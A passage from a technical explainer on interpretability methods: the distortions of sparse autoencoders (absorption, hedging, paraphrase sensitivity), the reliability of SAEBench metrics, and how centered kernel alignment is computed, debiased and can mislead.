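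Chanin and colleagues found this case in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Latent 6510 detected words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but did not activate on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to "short" and "SHORT", activated instead. Its direction had a small component along a linear probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as large as latent 6510's. But it activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the probe's direction. Ablating latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

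The hierarchy causes absorption, since every occurrence of "short" is also a word starting with S. In a simulation with four independent features, an SAE recovered all four perfectly, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only alongside another. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested, and changing the SAEs' size or sparsity didn't eliminate it.

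This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a latent to monitor a model. A latent for deception might miss the kinds of deception that are common enough to have their own latents, and its strongest examples would not reveal the gap. One way to find such gaps is to train an ordinary probe for the same property and look at the inputs where the probe and the latent disagree.

In 2025, Chanin and two co-authors described another distortion, feature hedging, which occurs when an SAE is too narrow for the number of correlated features. Suppose feature a is active on ten inputs and feature b is active on only five of those ten. Both have strength 1, their directions are orthogonal, and the SAE has only one latent. If the latent points along a, it misses b five times, for a total squared error of 5. The best direction is about 0.85a + 0.53b, which reduces the error to 1.9. This latent is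 active on the same ten inputs as a, so "a" seems the right label, but steering with it would also add b. Minimizing reconstruction error produces this mixing even without a sparsity penalty. A larger dictionary would have room for both features, but also more room for splitting and for combinations such as "blue square".

Latents can also switch off when a text is reworded. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often a latent that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. In TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the rate for rare latents fell from 64.5% to 49.7% when the limit on active latents rose from 32 to 128, even though reconstruction improved. With a higher limit, the scores around the cut-off are closer together, so a small change in wording can reorder them. Active latents nearest the cut-off switched off 94.1% of the time, compared with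 0.6% for those farthest above it. Some of these losses are legitimate, because a latent for a particular word should switch off when the paraphrase removes that word.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Researchers often summarise the effect of replacing h with the reconstruction ĥ as the share of the model's predictive ability that survives:

loss recovered = (loss with the layer zeroed − loss with ĥ) / (loss with the layer zeroed − normal loss)

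Leask and colleagues report this for their GPT-2 SAEs, and also report a stricter version that replaces the layer's activations with their average instead of with zeros.

| Latents | Squared error | Loss recovered, compared with zeros | Loss recovered, compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | 91.5% | 87.6% |
| 12,288 | 1.46 | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | 98.0% | 97.0% |

A figure like 98% can mislead because the baseline, a model with a zeroed layer, is very weak. If the normal loss were 3 and zeroing the layer raised it to 13, recovering 98% would leave the loss at 3.2. The model would then typically give the correct next token a probability about 18% lower than before. That is a substantial loss of ability, as in OpenAI's experiment with GPT-4. The gains also shrink as the dictionary grows. In the table, the last eightfold increase in size adds less than a percentage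 point on the first measure.

The error is also uneven across the text. The 768-latent SAE had an average squared error of 2.70 on inputs where the larger SAE's "make sure" latent was inactive, and 3.29 where it was active. The larger SAE's error rose too, but only half as much. Part of the smaller SAE's error therefore consists of specific content that it has no latent for.

Explained variance doesn't measure whether such content is important. In Khan and colleagues' sentiment experiments, removing less than 5% of the activations' squared length noticeably lowered accuracy. Even the fully trained SAE in Korznikov and colleagues' comparison left out 15% of the variance, which is a slightly different measure but a much larger share.

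Researchers can avoid degrading the model's performance by adding the error, h − ĥ, back to the reconstruction, as Chanin and colleagues did in their ablation tests. The model then behaves normally, and only the latent under study changes. But any explanation of the model's behaviour then includes the error, which nobody has interpreted and which the model may be using.

### Benchmarks that fall as training proceeds

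Researchers use SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for comparing SAEs, to decide which new designs are improvements. Chanin audited six of its metrics. Four are versions of tests described above: automated labels, causal editing, sparse probing on 5 datasets, and a newer form called sae-probes on 113 datasets. The other two involve removing latents. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased probe, such as one trained on data where every doctor is male, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the latents for gender are removed. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents that matter most to a probe for one profession and checks whether probes for other professions still work.

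The audit first ran each test five times on the same SAE, so any variation in the scores had to come from the test itself.

| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference between two single runs |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automated labels | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.086 |
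| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

TPP with 50 latents is close to useless for a single comparison, since the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the average score. The gap Korznikov and colleagues report, between scores of 0.69 and 0.72, is also too small for a single run of sparse probing to detect reliably. Their result therefore can't establish that the frozen random baseline is as good as the trained version.

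Chanin then tested four SAEs at different points in training. With 500 latents removed, both SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. At SCR's usual setting of 10 latents, the SCR score still fell for two of the four.

Chanin tested these scores on artificial data, where the true features are known. SCR at its usual setting ranked a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents removed, SCR had a correlation of −0.64 with how well the dictionaries matched the true features, so better SAEs tended to score worse. TPP at its usual setting had a correlation of about zero. Sparse probing scores agreed reasonably well with the true quality of the dictionaries, but with 16 latents nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 at detecting single features, so the test couldn't distinguish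 good dictionaries from mediocre ones.

Chanin considers sae-probes the most reliable of the six and advises against using SCR and TPP at all. But even sae-probes had difficulty detecting small differences. When Chanin trained four variants of one design with three seeds each, only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the others, a different variant scored best with each seed, so a small improvement reported from one training run may be due to chance.

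Studies of image models have found similar problems. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted the automated label test to images and validated it with a user survey. The standard metrics did not correlate with this test's scores or with one another. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, scored how well latents matched attributes that people had labelled, such as the pattern on a bird's belly, and subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. They also made pairs of images that differed in one attribute and checked whether the matching latents switched on or off. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to do worse on the image pairs, so the team recommends moderate sizes.

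### Attempts to repair SAEs

Several newer designs target particular distortions. A Matryoshka SAE is trained so that its first latents can reconstruct the activations without the rest. This small inner dictionary may have no latent for "short", so there is less pressure on a general latent such as "starts with S" to stay inactive on that word. But hedging is most likely in a small inner dictionary, and on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data the Matryoshka SAE recovered no more features than BatchTopK or JumpReLU. To address the paraphrase problem, Huang and colleagues added a training objective that keeps a text's active latents ranked above their closest competitors on the paraphrase. It raised the share of rare latents that stayed active by 8.83 percentage points, with little change in reconstruction.

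Other methods are meant to make dictionaries more consistent across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues list several, including tying latents to examples in the data, combining SAEs from different seeds, and training on text the model generated. For their own method, they pooled the latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE.

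Consistency makes results easier to replicate, but a consistent latent can still be wrong. Absorption lowers the loss whatever the seed, so every run could learn a "starts with S" latent that fails to fire on "short". Korznikov and colleagues recommend training their three frozen versions alongside any new design, with several seeds, and reporting the difference in score on each metric separately. A design that clearly beat all three would be stronger evidence that its directions come from the model.

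## What does centered kernel alignment measure?

Unlike probes and sparse autoencoders, centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two representations of the same inputs.

### Why not compare neurons?

Neuron 7 in one network has no special connection to neuron 7 in another, which makes it hard to compare networks by pairing up their neurons. Training starts from random weights, and nothing ties a particular function to a particular position. Shuffling the neurons in a layer and reordering the next layer's weights to match leaves the network's output unchanged. If the two layers being compared have different widths, some neurons have no counterpart.

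Searching for each neuron's best match in another network doesn't help much either. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) compared every pair of neurons across five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting weights. Across 100 million tokens, only 1–5% of neurons had counterparts that consistently activated on the same inputs.

The networks may still contain the same information, distributed differently across their neurons. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) trained two small networks on the same simple task from different starting weights. The most active neurons in the two networks responded quite differently, but suitable weighted sums of neurons gave almost identical patterns, apart from some flipped signs.

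CKA avoids having to match neurons between two representations by comparing inputs instead. It measures how similar each pair of inputs is within each representation, then how well the two sets of similarities agree.

### Building the score

Suppose two layers process the same three photographs. Layer A has two neurons and layer B has one. The numbers are invented.

| Photograph | Layer A | Layer B |
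|---|---|---|
| Cat | (4, 1) | 5 |
| Dog | (4, 3) | 5 |
| Truck | (1, 2) | 2 |

The first step is to compute a Gram matrix for each layer, which is a table of dot products between the layer's representations of every pair of inputs. If X is the matrix of representations, with one row per input, the Gram matrix is K = XXᵀ. Three photographs give a 3-by-3 table however many neurons the layer has, so the tables for A and B are the same size, and entries in the same position refer to the same pair of photographs.

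The second step is centering. If every activation in both layers were 100 higher, all the dot products would be huge and the two tables would look alike whatever the photographs showed. To prevent this, CKA subtracts from each entry the average of its row and the average of its column, then adds back the average of the whole table. In matrix form this is

K′ = HKH, where H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ

Here n is the number of inputs, I is the identity matrix and 11ᵀ is a matrix of ones. *SOTAlign* (2026) explains that the result is the same as subtracting each neuron's average before computing the dot products. Layer A's averages are 3 and 2, so its centered activations are (1, −1) for the cat, (1, 1) for the dog and (−2, 0) for the truck. Layer B's centered activations are 1, 1 and −2.

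The third step is to multiply the matching entries of the two centered tables and add up the products.

| Pair | Layer A | Layer B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and itself | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Dog and itself | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Truck and itself | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Cat and dog (counted twice) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat and truck (counted twice) | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| Dog and truck (counted twice) | −2 | −2 | 4 |

The total is 36. Dividing by (n − 1)², which is 4, gives 9. Statisticians call this quantity the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, and originally used it to test whether two sets of variables are independent:

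HSIC(K, L) = (1/(n − 1)²) × Σ K′ᵢⱼ L′ᵢⱼ

where L is the second layer's Gram matrix and the sum runs over all pairs of inputs i and j.

HSIC grows if either layer's activations get larger, so a value of 9 means little by itself. The last step is to divide by what each layer scores against itself:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

Layer A scores 10 against itself and layer B scores 9, so their CKA is 9/√90, or about 0.95. This is the cosine similarity of the two centered tables, with each table treated as one long list of numbers. For Gram matrices, the score lies between 0 and 1.

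### The linear form

There is a second way to get the same number. If X and Y are the two representations, with each neuron's average already subtracted, then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The matrix YᵀX contains the dot product of every neuron in one layer with every neuron in the other, taken across the inputs. In the example, layer B's neuron has values (1, 1, −2), and layer A's neurons have values (1, 1, −2) and (−1, 1, 0). The dot products are 6 and 0, so the numerator is again 36. The denominator is √40 × 6, and the score is again 0.95.

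The two forms agree because of a property of the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. It doesn't change when the first matrix in a product moves to the end:

Σ K′ᵢⱼ L′ᵢⱼ = trace(XXᵀYYᵀ) = trace(YᵀXXᵀY) = ‖YᵀX‖²

Comparing all pairs of inputs therefore gives the same result as comparing all pairs of neurons, and neither requires matching neurons between the layers. The linear form, which uses YᵀX, often takes much less computation. With 100,000 tokens, a Gram matrix has 10 billion entries, while YᵀX for layers of 896 and 2,048 activations has fewer than 2 million.

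### Other kernels

The "kernel" in the name is the function that measures how alike two inputs are. The linear kernel is the dot product. The most common alternative is the radial basis function, or RBF, which sets Kᵢⱼ = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²). This is 1 for two inputs with identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A small σ makes the score depend mostly on close neighbours. Kornblith and colleagues, who introduced CKA as a way of comparing neural networks, set σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs and found that the RBF and linear kernels usually gave similar results. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses an RBF kernel to compare a layer's activations for the same abstract rules written in two vocabularies that share no words. A high score suggests that the layer organizes its inputs by rule rather than by wording.

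### Changes that leave the score alone

Different changes to layer A in the example have very different effects on its similarity to layer B:

| Change to layer A | CKA with layer B |
|---|---|
| None | 0.95 |
| Swap the two neurons, or rotate the activations by any angle | 0.95 |
| Multiply every activation by 10 | 0.95 |
| Add 100 to the first neuron | 0.95 |
| Multiply only the second neuron by 3 | 0.32 |

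Rotation has no effect because it preserves every dot product between inputs. Uniform rescaling cancels in the final division, and centering removes the added constant. But stretching one neuron changes which photographs are close together. In layer A, only the second neuron separates the cat from the dog, and layer B doesn't separate them at all, so stretching that neuron makes the layers less similar.

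Stretching one neuron is an invertible linear map, a change that mixes or rescales neurons and that another such map can undo. Raghu and colleagues' method mostly ignores these maps, and there is a good argument for ignoring all of them. If a neuron's activation is tripled and the next layer divides its weights for that neuron by 3, the network's output stays exactly the same.

Kornblith and colleagues give several reasons for rejecting that argument. The most practical is a theorem about layers with at least as many neurons as there are inputs. Unless some input's activations are a weighted sum of the others', an invertible linear map can turn one such layer into any other of the same width. A score that these maps don't change therefore gives both layers the same similarity to any third representation, even if one layer is trained and the other is random. Some image networks have layers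 with more neurons than their training sets have images, so no realistic amount of data would solve the problem.

Their other reasons concern training. Under gradient descent, the usual training method, a network learns fastest along the directions in which its activations vary most, so stretching a direction can change what the network learns, while rotating all the activations together doesn't. The directions of greatest variation also tend to match across networks trained from different starting weights, and a score that ignored scale would miss this similarity.

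### Canonical correlation and SVCCA

The main alternative in 2019 was canonical correlation analysis, or CCA. It finds a weighted sum of neurons in each layer so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds more pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until the smaller layer has no directions left. The similarity score is usually the average of these correlations or of their squares.

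CCA gives a direction that accounts for 0.1% of a layer's variance as much weight as one that accounts for half. Raghu and colleagues considered many of the small directions mostly noise, so their method, SVCCA, keeps only the largest directions, enough to explain 99% of each layer's variance, before applying CCA. One of their networks classified images nearly as well when a layer of 512 neurons was reduced to the 25 directions that SVCCA ranked highest.

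CKA weights the directions instead of choosing a cut-off. A layer's principal components are the perpendicular directions along which its inputs vary most, in descending order. Let uᵢ be the inputs' positions along layer A's component i, scaled to length one, and let λᵢ be the sum of the squared positions before scaling. With vⱼ and μⱼ as the same quantities for layer B,

CKA = Σ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σ λᵢ² × √Σ μⱼ²)

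The average squared correlation in CCA uses the same (uᵢ · vⱼ)² terms without weights. In the example, layer A's components have weights of 6 and 2, and layer B's only component has a weight of 6 and exactly matches layer A's larger one, so the score is 0.95 even though layer B doesn't separate cats from dogs. CKA mostly measures whether the largest differences between inputs are the same in both layers.

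### Matching layers across networks

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a test for similarity scores. If two networks differ only in their starting weights, the third layer of one should be more similar to the third layer of the other than to the other's second or fourth. They trained ten small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. For each layer, they checked whether the most similar layer in each other network was the one in the same position. Random guessing would pick the correct layer about 11% of the time.

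| Score | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| CKA, linear kernel | 99.3% |
| CKA, RBF kernel, σ at 0.8 of the median distance | 99.3% |
| CKA, RBF kernel, σ at 0.2 of the median distance | 80.6% |
| Linear regression from one layer to the other | 45.4% |
| HSIC without the final division | 22.2% |
| SVCCA, average squared correlation | 15.1% |
| SVCCA, average correlation | 9.9% |
| CCA, average squared correlation | 10.6% |
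| CCA, average correlation | 1.4% |

The gap is large, but it depends on the type of network. The team repeated the test on ten transformers trained to translate English into German, taking activations at four points in each sublayer. This time every score did far better than chance. Linear CKA was right for 73.6% to 95.6% of sublayers, and SVCCA with squared correlations beat it at three of the four points. The older methods may have done better here because the transformers' layers all had the same width and there were 75,804 tokens to compare.

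A later benchmark, *ReSi* (2024), includes a related test of whether layers close together in a network score as more similar than layers farther apart. Across seven image models, CKA gave the expected order in 90–100% of comparisons and SVCCA in 58–86%. The results support using CKA to compare layers within an image network, although several other measures did nearly as well on some models.

### Maps of a network's layers

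Computing CKA for every pair of layers gives a square table, which researchers usually draw as a heatmap. Kornblith and colleagues used heatmaps to find out why adding layers eventually stopped helping. Doubling the depth of an image classifier raised its accuracy from 93.9% to 94.8%, but making it eight times as deep lowered accuracy to 91.3%. In the deepest version, more than half the layers were very similar to the last one. The accuracy of linear probes stopped rising less than halfway through the network, which confirmed that these layers contributed little.

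Heatmaps can also compare networks. Classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, had similar early layers but less similar later ones. Both differed much more from untrained networks, so the similarity came from training and not just from the shared design. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison that found the opposite pattern between convolutional networks and vision transformers, whose later layers were more alike than their early ones.

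Researchers now make similar maps of language models. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) takes activations at 11 points in every layer and computes CKA for every pair of points, which would be 61,776 pairs in a 32-layer model. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) keeps the user's question fixed and compares each layer's activations under two different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. A low score at some layer would suggest that the instructions changed how that layer arranges the question's tokens.

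### Block structure in wide and deep networks

In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) applied CKA to image classifiers called ResNets, with many widths and depths. Storing every activation for the whole test set would have taken too much memory, so they averaged HSIC over batches of 256 images. They used a version of HSIC that corrects for the inflation caused by small samples.

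As the networks became wider or deeper, a large bright square appeared on the heatmaps, showing that many consecutive layers had very similar representations. Nguyen and colleagues call this pattern block structure. It also appeared in narrower networks trained on less data, so it seems to depend on a network's size relative to its training set.

The weights in the CKA formula help explain the square. In the layers that form it, a single principal component accounted for most of each layer's variance and stayed almost unchanged from layer to layer. When one component dominates both layers, CKA reduces to the squared dot product of those two components, (u₁ · v₁)². After the team removed the first component from every layer, the square almost disappeared.

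The layers inside the block differed, because each applied a nonlinear function to its input. But linear probes improved little from one layer to the next, and deleting some of these layers barely reduced accuracy. In this case, a high CKA score did point to layers that were largely redundant.

Block structure appeared in every training run of the large networks, but representations inside the block differed much more between runs than those in layers outside it. Nguyen and Raghu (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the dominant component to a small group of images with similar simple statistics. These images produce such large activations that they determine most of the layer's arrangement. The group can differ between runs.

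Wide and deep networks without block structure had similar representations at corresponding fractions of their depth, but they made different mistakes. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, wide networks were slightly more accurate on structures and landscapes (74.9% against 74.6%), and deep networks on consumer goods (72.4% against 72.1%).

### Comparing models with brains and people

A brain recording can also be a matrix with one row per input and one column per electrode, neuron or small region of a scan. Since the columns don't have to match, CKA can compare such a recording with a layer of a model that processed the same images or sounds. *Do Models Hear Like Us?* (2026), for example, defines CKA between electrical recordings from people's scalps and the layers of language models that process audio.

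*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) compares two image networks with three areas of the visual system. V1, which processes images early, was most similar to the networks' early layers, and IT, a later area, to their late layers. The raw scores could mislead because an experiment records only a few of an area's neurons. Once the scores were corrected for this, the networks' similarity to the animals' brains, relative to the animals' similarity to one another, was about the same in all three areas.

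Neuroscientists had long used a similar method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares tables of how differently a brain or model responds to each pair of stimuli. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) notes that a centered form of RSA is equivalent to CKA. The usual versions of the two methods can still give somewhat different results. In *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), RSA and CKA results correlated at 0.91 across brain regions, but CKA scored early visual areas relatively lower and a region farther along higher, consistent with its emphasis on dominant components.

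One of the tables can come from human judgement. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares the similarities between colours in a language model with those in a colour space designed to match human perception. A high score means that colours that look alike to people tend to be close together in the model.

### The claim that models are converging

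*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of comparison to argue that neural networks converge on a shared representation as they become larger and more capable, even if their designs differ and one learns from images and another from text. It proposes that images and text are both partial records of the same world, and that the shared representation is a statistical model of that world.

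They expect this because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and training favours simple solutions.

Their main evidence uses a different score from CKA. For each input, they list its ten nearest neighbours in each representation and compute the share of neighbours the two lists have in common. Among 78 image models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another. The team then gave captions from Wikipedia to language models and the matching pictures to image models. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours for the captions agreed with the image models' neighbours for the pictures. More detailed captions also increased the agreement.

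Huh and colleagues chose a nearest-neighbour measure because CKA had shown only "a very weak trend". They considered CKA too strict for their purpose because it depends on how a model relates every pair of inputs, including unrelated ones such as an orange and Bill Gates. The highest agreement between language and image models was 0.16, or about 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. They leave open whether this is weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) have since re-examined the claim in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

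## When does a CKA score mislead?

CKA returns a number for any two matrices with the same number of rows, even if one of them contains random numbers. Whether 0.6 is a high score depends on how many inputs the researcher used, how wide the layers are and how unevenly their activations vary, which nobody can infer from the score alone.

### Few inputs and many activations

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) compares a 1,024 × 1,024 random matrix with other random matrices that have 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose as the number of columns grew, even though the matrices had nothing in common.

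The cause is the diagonal of the Gram matrix, which compares each input with itself. A diagonal entry is a sum of squares, so it is positive in every representation and grows in proportion to the number of activations, p. The other entries are sums of positive and negative products. For random activations these mostly cancel, so their typical size grows only with √p. There are n diagonal entries and about n² others, so the diagonal dominates once p is much larger than n. Both Gram matrices then look like multiples of the identity matrix, and any two multiples of the same matrix get a perfect similarity score from CKA. Even in the previous section's example with three photographs, the diagonal contributed 20 of the total 36.

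For two independent random matrices with n rows and with p_A and p_B columns, ordinary CKA is approximately

1 / √((1 + n/p_A)(1 + n/p_B))

If both matrices have 1,024 rows and the first has 1,024 columns, this gives 0.07 when the second has 10 columns, 0.5 when it has 1,024 and 0.71 when it has 250,000.

Brain research is especially prone to this problem because scanning time is expensive and each scan produces many measurements. Murphy and colleagues used scans of people looking at 720 pictures. The primary visual area, V1, had 997 measurement points on average, and an area that responds to faces had 112. Random data of these sizes would score 0.76 and 0.37, according to the formula, against a random layer with 100,000 activations. A researcher who saw such scores could easily and mistakenly conclude that the network resembles V1 about twice as closely as it resembles the face area.

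Murphy and colleagues then compared the real scans with two image networks. As a control, they shuffled the scans, so that a network's activations for one picture were paired with a person's response to another. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for the correct order than for the shuffled one. With magnetic recordings from outside the skull, the two scores were the same.

The repair is to leave out the comparisons of an input with itself. Set the diagonal of the Gram matrix K to zero, let Rᵢ be the sum of row i and T the sum of the whole matrix, and replace each remaining entry with

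K″ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − Rᵢ/(n − 2) − Rⱼ/(n − 2) + T/((n − 1)(n − 2))

The diagonal stays at zero. The divisors differ from those in ordinary centering so that every row still adds up to zero without its diagonal entry. Doing the same to the other Gram matrix, L, gives

debiased CKA = Σ K″ᵢⱼ L″ᵢⱼ / √(Σ K″ᵢⱼ² × Σ L″ᵢⱼ²)

This score lies between −1 and 1 and is close to 0 for unrelated representations. On the brain data, it was about zero for random and shuffled responses and slightly positive for correctly ordered scans. It also reproduced the known match between the order of visual areas and the order of a network's layers. It showed no similarity for the magnetic recordings.

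Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, found the same bias with language models. They gave 1,024 picture captions to Qwen3-14B, asked it to imagine each scene, and compared its activations with an image model's activations for the actual pictures. Averaging over all the tokens it generated gave a higher debiased CKA than using any single token. To check that this wasn't a side effect of averaging, they added random noise to the averaged activations. Ordinary CKA went up, although noise contains no information about the pictures. Debiased CKA went down when the captions matched the pictures, and stayed about the same when the researchers had shuffled the pairs.

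Debiasing removes the inflation, but scores still vary with the choice of inputs. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA between image models was stable across random sets of 10,000 images. With a narrow RBF kernel, scores varied slightly more, even with 30,000.

### Recordings of only some neurons

An electrode array records only a tiny fraction of the neurons in a brain area. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* shows that sampling so few neurons lowers debiased CKA. The denominator compares each representation with itself, so it includes products in which the same neuron appears twice. These products are always positive, and with few neurons they make up a large part of the total. The numerator compares two separate sets of neurons and has no such terms, so the ratio is too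 small.

The size of the error depends on how many directions a representation really uses. If λᵢ is the variance along principal component i, the effective dimension is

γ = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Ten equally large components give γ = 10, while one large component and many tiny ones give a value near 1. With q_A and q_B recorded neurons,

expected debiased CKA ≈ true CKA / √((1 + (γ_A − 1)/q_A)(1 + (γ_B − 1)/q_B))

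Suppose two brain areas have identical representations with an effective dimension of 300. Recording 100 neurons from each gives a CKA score of about 0.25 instead of 1. Recording 1,000 neurons from each raises the score to 0.77.

The corrected estimator also leaves out every product of a neuron with itself. It needs the activations themselves, because a Gram matrix has already summed over the neurons. The paper tests it on recordings from two monkeys that viewed thousands of pictures, with about a thousand electrodes in each animal. The researchers split the electrodes in one brain area into two groups, whose true similarity should have been 1 on average. Debiased CKA fell well short of this, while the corrected version came close even with few electrodes. Between the two animals, the corrected similarity was about 0.6 in V1, 0.45 in V4 (an intermediate area) and 0.3 in IT (a late one). When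 the researchers compared V4 and IT with image networks, the older estimates were still changing as the last electrodes were added.

This contradicts part of what Murphy and colleagues concluded. They presented debiased CKA as insensitive to the number of neurons because it stayed at zero for random matrices of any width. But the formula multiplies the true similarity by a factor, and zero times any factor is zero. Their test couldn't have revealed the problem. (It may also be one reason their scores for real scans were so low. They suspected the small number of pictures.)

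Someone comparing two complete layers of artificial networks has all the neurons and doesn't need this correction.

### A few inputs or directions that dominate

CKA squares the entries of the Gram matrices, so inputs with very large activations can determine the whole score. Take a layer with two activations and 100 photographs. The first activation is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats. The second is 1 for outdoor pictures and −1 for indoor ones, with half of each animal outdoors. Now increase the first activation for a single outdoor dog. A classifier that calls everything above 0 a dog still gets every photograph right, but CKA changes drastically:

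| First activation for that dog | CKA with the original layer | CKA with an unrelated layer after the same change to the same photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 11 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 21 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 101 | 0.04 | 0.98 |

One photograph in a hundred can produce a low CKA score between a layer and an earlier version of it, or a score near 1 between two unrelated layers. Debiasing removes the effect of each input's dot product with itself, but it doesn't solve the problem if the activations of several inputs shift in the same direction, because their large dot products with one another remain.

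Davari and colleagues studied this weakness in a series of papers from 2022 onwards. According to Murphy and colleagues' summary of the results, moving a subset of the inputs can change CKA a great deal, and a targeted change can raise or lower the score without affecting what the network does. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes a further experiment in which Davari and colleagues altered several layers until the CKA scores between them matched values chosen in advance, yet the network's behaviour hardly changed.

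Large networks produce a similar effect without such deliberate changes. The block structure in the previous section came from small groups of images with unusually large activations. A sensible check is to recompute CKA without the most extreme inputs, or without the largest principal component, and see whether the pattern remains.

Dominant directions also hide damage. If someone deletes some of a layer's principal components and compares the result with the original, the formula from the previous section reduces to

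CKA = √(Σ λᵢ² over the components kept / Σ λᵢ² over all components)

Suppose a layer has one component with a variance of 10 and a hundred with a variance of 0.5 each. The hundred small components account for 83% of the total variance, but deleting them all still leaves a CKA of 0.89 with the original layer.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured how much this matters in BERT. They deleted components from its last layer, smallest first, and trained probes on what was left to tell positive from negative film reviews. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the usual difference between two BERTs trained from different random starting weights.

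| Measure | Components deleted before the change is detectable | Probe accuracy at that point (80% before) |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

By the time CKA detected the damage, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing, which would be right half the time. The Procrustes distance rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap. Projection-weighted CCA is a version of CCA that gives more weight to directions that account for more of a layer's activations. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) later repeated the test on an image network and put CKA's threshold at 99%.

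Projection-weighted CCA, the most sensitive measure in the table, failed a different test. Ding and colleagues compared BERTs that differed only in their starting weights. Layer 7 of one network scored as less similar to layer 7 of the other than to any layer in its own network. CKA did much better on this test and could distinguish the other network's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 of the same network. Its emphasis on large directions makes it insensitive to random differences between training runs, but also to some real differences. The Procrustes distance was a reasonable compromise on both tests, and it did consistently well when Ding and colleagues checked which measures tracked differences in probe accuracy.

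Evidence from other experiments is mixed. The survey cites one in which deleting neurons from image networks changed CKA and Procrustes scores roughly in line with changes in the networks' behaviour, and others in which CKA tracked behaviour less well than other similarity measures did. Researchers can also test behaviour directly by model stitching, which feeds one network's activations into the later layers of another through a small trained connection. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that scores from a variant of CKA could differ considerably from the similarity measured by stitching.

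### Noise that hides a shared representation

Two networks can contain exactly the same representation and still have a CKA near zero. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) looked for networks that solve a task in different ways by penalizing each new network for resembling an earlier one. A network could reduce a CKA-based penalty by keeping the old solution in a few dimensions and filling the others with large, irrelevant activity.

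They worked out how low the score could go. Suppose the original representation, X, uses only k independent directions. The copy, Y, contains the same k directions, rotated, plus many columns of random noise. If there are far more noise columns than inputs, each input's noise has about the same length and is nearly at right angles to every other input's. As the noise gets stronger, Y's Gram matrix therefore approaches a multiple of the identity matrix, and CKA approaches

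‖X‖² / (√n × ‖XᵀX‖), which is at most √(k/n)

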